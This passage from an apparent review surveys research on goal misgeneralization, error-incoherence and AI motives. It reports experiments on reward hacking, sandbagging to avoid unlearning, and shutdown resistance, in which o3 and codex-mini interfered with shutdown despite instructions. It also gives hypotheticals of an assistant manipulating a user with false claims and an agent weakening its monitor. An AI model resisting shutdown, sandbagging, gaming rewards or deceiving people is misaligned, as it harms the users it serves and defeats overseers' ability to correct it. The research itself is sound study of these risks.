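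An agent that follows a yellow object in one test might have a stable preference or only a habit that fits that test. To look for stable preferences, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some in one stage and most in two stages with a different target in each. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. They used some of each agent's choices to estimate a single score for every object. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

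Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Features valued in the first stage of training often kept their value after the second, even when the new target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new features. A small mathematical model predicted much of this from the training history, including the preferences of two-stage agents when it had been fitted only to one-stage agents. These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, but they weaken the idea that a wrong goal is an unpredictable accident and suggest that the last stage of training doesn't simply overwrite the earlier ones.

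### The ability to do the right thing

The definition used by Langosco and colleagues can mistake a failure of perception for a wrong goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent could detect a coin only when it lay against a wall. If the coin were moved away from the wall, the agent would run purposefully to the end of the level and score nothing, so it would count as having a wrong goal. But even with the right goal, it could not have fetched a coin it could not see.

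Shah and colleagues therefore added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If it isn't, they call the failure a capability failure. On their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the system has this capability but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. Like Dennett, they do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to feel any desire for it.

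A useful definition of "capable" can't simply repeat what the system did. Under one provisional definition, a system can do a task if changing its instructions or training it a little further would make it do the task well, compared with the effort of training it from scratch. This condition is testable, but it leaves open how much training counts as a little. If an agent starts fetching relocated coins after a few examples, it probably already had the ability, but if it needs a few million, it may have learned the ability from them.

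The condition is useful for agents that set their own targets. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that plan by imagining situations and then trying to reach them. Most of these systems accepted any imagined situation as a target, including ones they could never reach. To an onlooker, this could easily look like pursuit of a strange goal. Zhao added a component that estimates whether targets are feasible and rejects those that aren't, and performance improved considerably in several kinds of planning agents. The agents had apparently lacked knowledge of which targets were feasible, so their failure was closer to one of capability.

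### One agent, both failures

The clearest comparison comes from an agent that Shah and colleagues took from other DeepMind research and did not design to fail. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one, and it can see the rewards it has received. In training it often had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

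When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Doing nothing or moving at random usually brings a total reward of 0 or 1, so the breakdown did little harm. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before. It followed the partner to the wrong spheres, collected repeated penalties, and scored far lower than an agent that moves at random. It could see the negative rewards throughout, so it had the information it needed to stop and look for the right order.

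This result supports the claim that goal failures can be worse than failures of competence. Most failures in this environment score near zero. To score far below zero, a system has to cross difficult ground repeatedly and arrive at the wrong places, which takes the same skill as success. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an agent capably pursuing a wrong objective can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent risks only accidents.

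How much worse a goal failure is than an incompetent one, however, depends on the environment. In the sphere world, agents are penalised for wrong visits but not for standing still. In CoinRun, an agent scores zero whether it falls into a pit or runs expertly past the coin. A driverless car that steers at random can kill people without pursuing any goal. The sphere experiment shows that a skilled system can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent one rarely would. This matters most in environments where such outcomes are possible and a system that breaks down can do little damage.

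### Language models

Shah and colleagues included an early case from the language model Gopher. They showed it ten examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given an expression with one or three unknowns, the model behaved sensibly. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the sum, but the examples were as consistent with asking a question every time as with asking only when a value was unknown.

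Their other case was less certain. InstructGPT, a model tuned with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training had contained few harmful questions and it had learned to be informative whatever the request. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and may have rewarded this kind of answer. In that case the feedback was flawed and the model had not misgeneralized.

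Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on versions in which the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could find them either by solving the problem or by picking A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. It now chose A 94 percent of the time, up from 26 percent.

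The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and in many cases they calculated the right number and then chose A anyway. These cases show the ability that Shah and colleagues require, so damage to the models' mathematics does not fully explain their low accuracy. For one model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a separate AI judge found this pattern in 66 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent when the training answers had been shuffled. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found it in 19 percent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both measures show a large rise.

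It is less clear that these models had acquired a goal. "Always choose A" is as simple a rule as "always go right", and the agents-and-devices test could easily classify a model that follows it as a device. The model would then meet the condition about ability without looking much like an agent. Mishra and colleagues also asked a single question with a harmful option and an honest one. The most susceptible model chose the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. A reader who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had acquired bad values, when it was choosing options by their position.

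The habit of choosing A also spread to questions on other subjects, though that test had only 50 questions. Two larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems under the same biased training, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone does not explain the difference. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, some models recovered. Others appeared to improve on mathematics but still tended to choose A on other subjects, including two training runs of a small Qwen model that chose it on about 84 percent of the general questions.

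A second 2026 experiment rules out inability as the explanation because it used the same questions under two labels. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small Google model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. At first, the model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original model's 65. On identical questions labelled B, it fell from 40 percent to zero because the model now played Alice almost every time.

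Barzdukas and colleagues propose that training can select among behaviours a model already contains. In their simplified mathematical version, every behaviour that earns less than the highest training reward eventually disappears, however good it is elsewhere. If several behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that starts ahead increases its lead. This could explain goal misgeneralization in general, since a wrong goal and the intended one tie in training by definition. The outcome would then depend on which was more prominent at the start.

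The authors describe their set-up as deliberately artificial. They built the refusals in, so the experiment shows that training can suppress an ability without destroying it, but not how often this happens in ordinary development. Both studies used models far less capable than the leading ones of late 2026.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly across many subjects. Both are forms of unintended generalization, but a model trained on harmful advice has been taught something wrong, whereas the models that learned to choose A had seen only correct answers.

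### Would anyone deploy such a system?

In her 2023 review, Hadshar questioned how much the games show about real danger. Some of the demonstrations she found had a crude difference between training and test, and none had caused real-world harm. She argued that outside toy settings, a wrong goal often damages performance too. Her example was a program for diagnosing skin cancer that had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. The program is bad at detecting cancer in more varied photographs, even though it can be described as competently pursuing the goal of detecting rulers. A hospital that tested it properly would not use it. Systems with very wrong goals are therefore unlikely to be deployed.

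The language-model experiments partly support this. If a model always chose A, anyone who shuffled the answers would notice within minutes that something was wrong, even if they couldn't identify the kind of failure. Ordinary testing probably removes the worst cases from many everyday products.

The objection depends on testers thinking of a situation in which the two goals lead to different behavior. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that schedules a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learns to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever she prefers. No test in 2019 would have exposed the difference. When she asks for a video call after the pandemic begins, the assistant uses its knowledge of her tastes and a false claim about vaccines to talk her into going out. Many other features of the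 world stay fixed during training and testing but could change later.

Barzdukas and colleagues reproduced a version of this problem using dates. Training their model on tasks labelled 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Training on the 2026 tasks then fixed its performance on those, but not on the 2027 tasks. A developer who kept testing on current tasks would see good results each time. Shah and colleagues add a more troubling possibility, a system that knows it will be shut down if it behaves badly and so behaves well for as long as that is true. Such a system would perform excellently in testing because of its wrong goal.

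Testing therefore filters out wrong goals that show up often and early, leaving the ones that matter for the classical argument. Hadshar similarly concludes that flawed specifications could cause large-scale harm only if they were subtle enough to pass into high-stakes use and then diverged extremely. She also points out that behaviour alone cannot prove that a system has learned a goal rather than a rule of thumb that looks like one.

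Nobody has yet measured how common such hidden differences are. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that many of their examples could not be used to estimate this, because they had designed those examples to go wrong. They proposed varying features that stay constant in training, one at a time, and counting how many lead the system to pursue the wrong goal skilfully.

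## Consistent errors and random errors: measuring the mixture

A system that skilfully pursues a wrong goal should make much the same error whenever it faces the same situation, as the CoinRun agents did when they repeatedly ran past the coin to the end of the level. A confused system may fail differently on each attempt, so researchers can run a system many times on one task and measure how much of its error repeats, without first guessing its goal. Hägele and colleagues did this with language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026. They found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the less their errors repeated, and took this as evidence against one assumption of the classical argument. Critics soon objected that the measure doesn't capture what that argument is about.

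### The hot mess theory

The idea goes back to an essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the paper. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted the classical argument's assumption that a superintelligent machine would pursue its goals far more consistently than people do. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals, change them and sabotage themselves. He also pointed to language models, whose unexpected behavior was poorly conceived and depended on small details of wording or on chance. They were almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. His hypothesis, the hot mess theory, was that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

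He tested it by surveying 14 acquaintances, all researchers in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which he described in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

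The survey measures opinions, and the raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot and suggested that it might mislead because people understand fewer of a smarter creature's actions. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so.

Even if the trend is real, it doesn't make intelligent systems harmless. One reader restated the reasoning of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* as a short argument, which needs the premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. People are a counterexample, since the survey's respondents ranked them as less coherent than simpler animals whose survival depends on them. Sohl-Dickstein himself had pointed out that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If its capability grows tenfold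 while that fraction halves, it becomes five times as effective. He believed that experiments could show which of the two changes faster.

### Bias and variance

In a footnote, the essay restated the hypothesis in statistical terms, and the 2026 paper turned that footnote into a measurement. Suppose one kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high, while another is right on average but gives a different reading each time. The error of the first scale is all bias, and the error of the second is all variance. For any system whose output is a number, bias is the difference between its average output and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of its outputs from their own average. The two add up to the average squared error:

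error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure ranges from 0, when every run ends in the same wrong outcome, to 1, when the error has no systematic part. Statisticians usually apply the formula to a model that they train many times, to see how much the result depends on chance events in training. The researchers here used finished models and varied only the random sampling of the model's output and, in some tests, the worked examples in its instructions.

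Hägele and colleagues connect bias with the classical argument because a system committed to a wrong goal would use its skill to bring about the same wrong outcome every time. Random errors cannot all serve one aim, so a system that mostly makes random errors would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

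A wrong goal should produce consistent errors, but ignorance can produce them too, so consistency alone doesn't show that a system has a wrong goal. For example, a chatbot that drops the same carried digit on every attempt has an error that is all bias, but it has no goal of getting sums wrong.

Language models make many mistakes of this sort. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of real public policies and asked each question ten times. Taking the most common answer removes random errors, but it raised accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 percent, and from 69 to 71.9 percent on one group of cases with counter-intuitive results. The models usually repeated the same wrong answer. When a policy in the counter-intuitive group had increased something, most of the wrong answers were that it had caused a decrease. The models seem to have relied on a false intuitive theory,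 and nothing suggests that they wanted to mislead anyone.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, posed each question with two different sets of documents. One of Google's Gemini models was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it got the first wrong as when it got the first right. For the other models, the figure ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The study attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs. That goes a little too far, because a model that knows the answers to easy questions and guesses at random on hard ones would also tend to fail both versions. Neither false beliefs nor random guessing involves a wrong goal.

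### A question with four options

The formula needs adapting for multiple-choice questions because their answers are letters, and the paper gives three ways to do this. The easiest to follow treats each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If the correct answer is A, the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

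Suppose a model answers A in 90 percent of runs and B in the rest. Its average list is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which differs from the correct list by 0.1 in two places, so bias² is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Its average error is 10 percent of 2, or 0.2. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and 0.18 / 0.2 gives an error-incoherence of 0.90. The same calculation for three other models gives these results:

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
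|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Each option equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A in 90% of runs, the rest spread evenly | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| A in 90% of runs, B in the rest | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

The models in the last two rows get almost the same score, although one makes scattered mistakes and the other always makes the same mistake. Whenever all of a model's wrong answers are the same, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. If *q* is the share of right answers, bias² is 2(1 − *q*)² and the error is 2(1 − *q*), so bias accounts for a share of 1 − *q* and variance for the remaining *q*. A model that behaves well 99% of the time and otherwise always makes the same harmful choice has an error-incoherence of 0.99, so the measure barely distinguishes a rare but systematic wrong choice from random noise.

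### What the experiments found

In summer 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test, exam questions on many subjects from MMLU, and safety questions, such as how they felt about humans switching them off. They also worked on 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench, where automated tests check the changes a model makes to a program. The team collected at least 30 samples for each question, usually by running the science and exam questions three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

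Their most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions, on every task and for every model. On one safety question about being disconnected, which the team picked because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every sample. Some safety questions had no list of options and so no single correct answer, so the team converted the answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and measured how far apart they were. The answers usually spread further apart as the reasoning got longer.

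Model size had a less regular effect. The team grouped the exam questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, since long reasoning went with low accuracy. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on the easy groups but rose, though noisily, on the hardest group. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, while error-incoherence in Meta's Llama 3 models did not rise even on the hardest questions.

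In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Because that point is known, the team could test whether a network learns where to go before it learns to get there reliably. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 example paths. Each trained network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The team concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they became reliable at pursuing it.

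Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of different sizes. With *E* answers in a group, variance fell to about 1/*E* of its original value and bias stayed the same. For the model that answers A in 90 percent of runs and B in the rest, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02, which equals its bias². Its error-incoherence would therefore fall from 0.90 to 0.5. An AI agent often can't use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a company's files can't be repeated and averaged.

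All these tasks had a clear right answer, and the team believed that training had not rewarded anything seriously different from it. To predict what happens when training does reward the wrong thing, they divided bias into two parts: how far the model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. As models improve, variance and the first part of bias should both shrink towards zero. The second part stays the same size, so it would come to dominate the error. For example, an agent that perfectly maximized its CoastRunners score would circle the lagoon on every run. Hägele and colleagues therefore conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Their results count only against the prediction that capable systems will consistently pursue goals they weren't trained on.

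### What "incoherent" means

The original paper and its accompanying blog post called this measure "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled or works against itself. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that the paper and post switch between the two meanings and draw conclusions about muddled agents from a statistic that doesn't measure muddle. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever fails. RobertM saw no reason to expect such a model to be unable to pursue goals contrary to human interests.

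One author conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also listed two kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run go together. The team then changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and softened the blog post, which now calls the results "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may look more like industrial accidents. An author apologised for the first version of the post, saying the team had put it together much more hastily than the paper.

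The classical argument depends more on consistency within a run than on consistency between runs. A system could pick a wrong goal at random at the start of each run and then pursue it competently for a month. Its errors would differ from run to run, so its error-incoherence would be high, but a single run could cause a disaster. David Johnston, who defended the paper against parts of RobertM's critique, thought such a system would be unstable, because if it can lose track of yesterday's goal, it will probably lose track of today's as well and end up flailing. This is less convincing for language models, because a model can reread what it has written during a run, including any goal it has adopted, but usually starts the next run without that text.

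The authors and RobertM also disagreed about the case where the error is very small and nearly all variance. An author replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model had not been trained to pursue would then vary between copies and over time. That holds for the situations the researchers measured, but RobertM was worried about systems that behave well only while people are testing them. The author answered that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the tests included a situation in which the system was willing to act. Otherwise, they would record a small and mostly random error, as they would for a system with no hidden goal.

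RobertM objected that the experiment with the bowl-shaped surface confuses inability with propensity, which is what a system tends to do. The small networks had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were trying to reach some other point. So the rapid fall in bias shows growing skill. An author replied that the distinction was confusing, because inability can itself give a system a tendency to behave in a certain way. But the distinction matters for safety, because more skill fixes only inability. Johnston still saw some evidence in the experiment that models learn the right target early, and complained that RobertM had not addressed it. Since the training data contained only paths to the right target, the experiment doesn't show what a network would learn if two targets fitted its training equally well, as they did in CoinRun.

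Neither side found a clear relationship between size and error-incoherence. RobertM first wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. After Johnston pointed to the mixed results, RobertM changed this to say that coherence "remained unchanged or increased" in most of them. An author countered that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of the three settings that the paper compares side by side, the survey of opinions and the bowl-shaped surface. The relationship was mixed in the third setting, which used actual language models.

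This weakens the case for extrapolating to much stronger systems. The author relied on the history of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size and its performance that researchers find in small systems and that often hold in much larger ones. The author thinks such relationships predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But a relationship has to be regular before anyone can extrapolate from it, and according to the paper itself, the effect of size depends on the experiment.

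The paper also gave a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent errors. Systems that steadily optimise a fixed objective are infinitely rare among all systems that change over time according to some rule. RobertM replied, quoting Anthropic's Claude, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. One of the paper's authors agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work hard for every useful property. But AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. The rarity of optimisers doesn't show whether this work will make systems reliable before or after it gives them the right goals.

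Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes unpredictable. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and a measure based on variance would count that randomness as noise. This would matter for a system that competes with people, though not for exam questions with one right answer.

Johnston gave perhaps the fairest assessment of how much the experiments show. On the classical view, a system's skills carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does, so its failures there should be skilful and therefore consistent. Finding scattered errors instead counts slightly against this view. Johnston called such a finding "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

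### Length and difficulty

Another criticism concerned the paper's main result, that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the rise.

The researchers tested this by splitting the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median for that question. Both halves contain the same questions, so the difficulty is the same. Accuracy was also nearly the same, but error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts. A similar comparison by number of actions on the programming problems gave the same result.

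The critic knew of this comparison and found it unconvincing. On many questions, a short argument might make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument could make nearly any of them look plausible. Long attempts would then reach more varied answers because of how the question is built, whichever model was answering. The data don't rule this out. The correlation still holds, but it doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes a model's errors more random.

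Another of the paper's experiments points the other way. Developers can give some models a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them think for longer. When the researchers deliberately increased this budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggested that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves. An unusually long attempt may be only a symptom of a run that has already gone wrong.

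Difficulty does not account for the result, however. The worked example shows that error-incoherence tends to rise with accuracy if the pattern of wrong answers stays the same. The models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, so this effect alone should have lowered error-incoherence on those questions, but error-incoherence rose.

### Later measurements

The same effect of accuracy creates a false impression when small and large models are compared. In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalysed the data on models of different sizes in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. For these models, the original paper had applied a logarithmic version of the formula to single-letter answers. Graham and colleagues showed that this version counts practically all the error as variance if the most common answer is correct. They fed invented answers to a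 three-option question into the original team's code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and was right once scored 0.125. Guessing equally among the three options scored 0.940, where squared error would give 0.5.

Changing the formula does not remove the problem. The score for a whole test is the total variance divided by the total error, and questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way lower it, because they add a lot to the error and nothing to the variance. Suppose that on a ten-question test, a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of the first five questions. It answers the other five correctly in 80 percent of runs and gives one particular wrong answer to each in the rest. A large model always gets the first five right and answers the other five correctly in 90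 percent of runs, again with one particular wrong answer to each in the rest. The large model departs from its usual answer half as often as the small one, but with squared error, its error-incoherence is 0.90 and the small model's is 0.13.

Graham and colleagues then applied four more familiar measures to the same data, including how often two sampled answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gives something other than its usual answer. On the hardest fifth of the exam questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the science questions gave the same result. So the larger models contradicted themselves less often, even where their error-incoherence was higher. The two findings are compatible because Hägele and colleagues set out to measure the makeup of a model's errors, not their number. But the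 hot mess theory predicted that behaviour itself would become less consistent as intelligence increased, and in these three families the opposite happened.

Two other studies from autumn 2026 looked only at wrong answers and measured how often they matched. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3's answers with and without written reasoning, using the same network for both. Two sizes of the model answered each question from five tests eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model had reasoned. On the four-option science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65 to 77 percent for the smaller model and from 61 to 74 percent for the larger one. It would be 33 percent if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Reasoning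 also made the models more accurate, so the questions they still got wrong might have been only those with one tempting mistake. But the difference remained in all nine comparisons limited to questions that both modes had got wrong at least twice.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examined questions on which most of a model's samples reached a wrong answer. These wrong answers also clustered on one option more than chance would predict, and the clustering was stronger in larger models and in reasoning models.

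These results don't necessarily contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*, because the measures differ. If a model gives the correct answer A in 90 percent of runs and the wrong answer B in the rest, its error-incoherence is 0.90 even though its wrong answers all match. A model can therefore err only some of the time but make the same mistake whenever it does. This pattern should not reassure anyone worried about a system that usually behaves well and occasionally does one particular harmful thing. It also isn't evidence of a wrong goal, since a tempting misconception would produce the same pattern.

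Graham and colleagues also questioned whether variation in a model's answers always reflects incoherence. A perfectly coherent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. Sonnet 4, for example, may have kept changing its answer about being disconnected because it had no preference. To exclude such cases, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involved high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. The test is deliberately lenient, and Graham and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't prove a model is coherent.

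Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less consistent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same account of itself every time Graham and colleagues asked who it was. A copy trained to write insecure code, a standard way of producing emergent misalignment, gave five incompatible accounts in 20 replies and averaged about 2.4 positions per question across all the questions. It had also become worse at school mathematics, so lost ability may account for part of its inconsistency, but some of the other retrained models contradicted themselves without any such loss. Researchers study these models as stand-ins for AI with bad goals, and usually report how often the models give harmful answers. That rate doesn't distinguish a model with one stable bad goal from one that switches between several incompatible characters.

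## Telling confusion from a wrong goal in language models

Researchers cannot learn why a model makes an error by measuring how often the error repeats. Suppose an AI company discovers that its coding agent has put a security hole into the program that monitors the agent. Gerson and Aditya use a case like this in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* to explain why motives matter. The agent may have misunderstood its task, or it may have been weakening the company's oversight on purpose. The log of its actions could be identical in both cases, but the company should respond very differently to each.

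### Checks on a suspicious result

Gerson and Aditya also describe a test whose results could reflect either confusion or a wrong goal. They told DeepSeek's R1 model that they were evaluating it for deployment and gave it arithmetic questions it could answer almost perfectly. According to a file in its working folder, the developers would not deploy any model that scored above 50 percent and would put it through "unlearning" instead. R1 scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs. It seemed to be sandbagging, or hiding an ability for strategic reasons.

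The researchers first read the reasoning R1 wrote before it answered. R1 often quoted a sentence in its instructions about determining "whether you can be deployed", combined this with the 50 percent rule, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites experiments in which models changed their answers because of a hint and usually didn't mention the hint in their reasoning.

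To test the hypothesis, Gerson and Aditya clarified the instructions by removing the sentence about deployment and marking the 50 percent rule, in two different ways, as text not meant for the model. R1's low scores fell to 6.5 percent of runs in one version and 4.2 percent in the other, close to the rate at which it fails when it has every reason to do well. With the same changes, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 percent to zero. Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. This conclusion is a little too strong, because a model told to ignore a rule also has less reason to act on the incentive in it. Aditya and Gerson warn in a companion post, *Why did my model do that?*, that it can be hard to know what a change of wording has changed.

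None of this would have been informative if R1 had been bad at arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to confirm that a model can do the intended task, the condition Shah and colleagues added to the definition of goal misgeneralization. But cheating can make tests of ability unreliable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill it lacks, and if it later fails at a similar task without cheating, researchers may mistake its inability for unwillingness.

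Repeating the run helps to separate a pattern from an accident. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One wrong call may be a mistake, and only a record of many calls could show that the player is cheating. More runs also make a clean result stronger evidence. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. That is 3 percent after 100 runs and 0.3 percent after 1,000. At a rate of 0.3 percent, an agent that handles a million tasks would misbehave in about 3,000 of them.

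Researchers can also vary details that should make no difference to a model with the suspected goal, such as the date or the amount of unrelated email in its inbox. If these details change the model's behavior as much as a threat to replace it does, self-preservation is a weak explanation.

But changing one detail at a time can miss causes. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to improve a company's email to investors. In 65 percent of runs, the model disclosed or raised concerns about the company's main client, which was using the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Moving the client to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent after the researchers removed several of the model's other reasons for speaking up. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change, though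 ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

### The dispute over shutdown

The most public use of these checks was in a dispute about whether models resist being shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from Palisade Research, describes the original test, in which a model had to solve a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer was about to shut down. In 79 of the first 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish.

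Palisade then gave the models the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models had never resisted, even without the instruction.

Commenters objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that let the computer shut down could not finish its problems. Palisade tried four clearer wordings, all of which told the model to accept shutdown even if the task was incomplete. The last also gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

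Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, appeared soon afterwards. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions:

| Conditions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
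| The same, with a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished its task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. Trying to save its work or submit its answers early counted as non-compliance, so Gemini's 93 percent non-compliance in the first row may include runs in which it did not resist. Palisade counted only successful interference as non-compliance. This difference may explain why Gemini complied every time in Palisade's test but only 84 percent of the time here.

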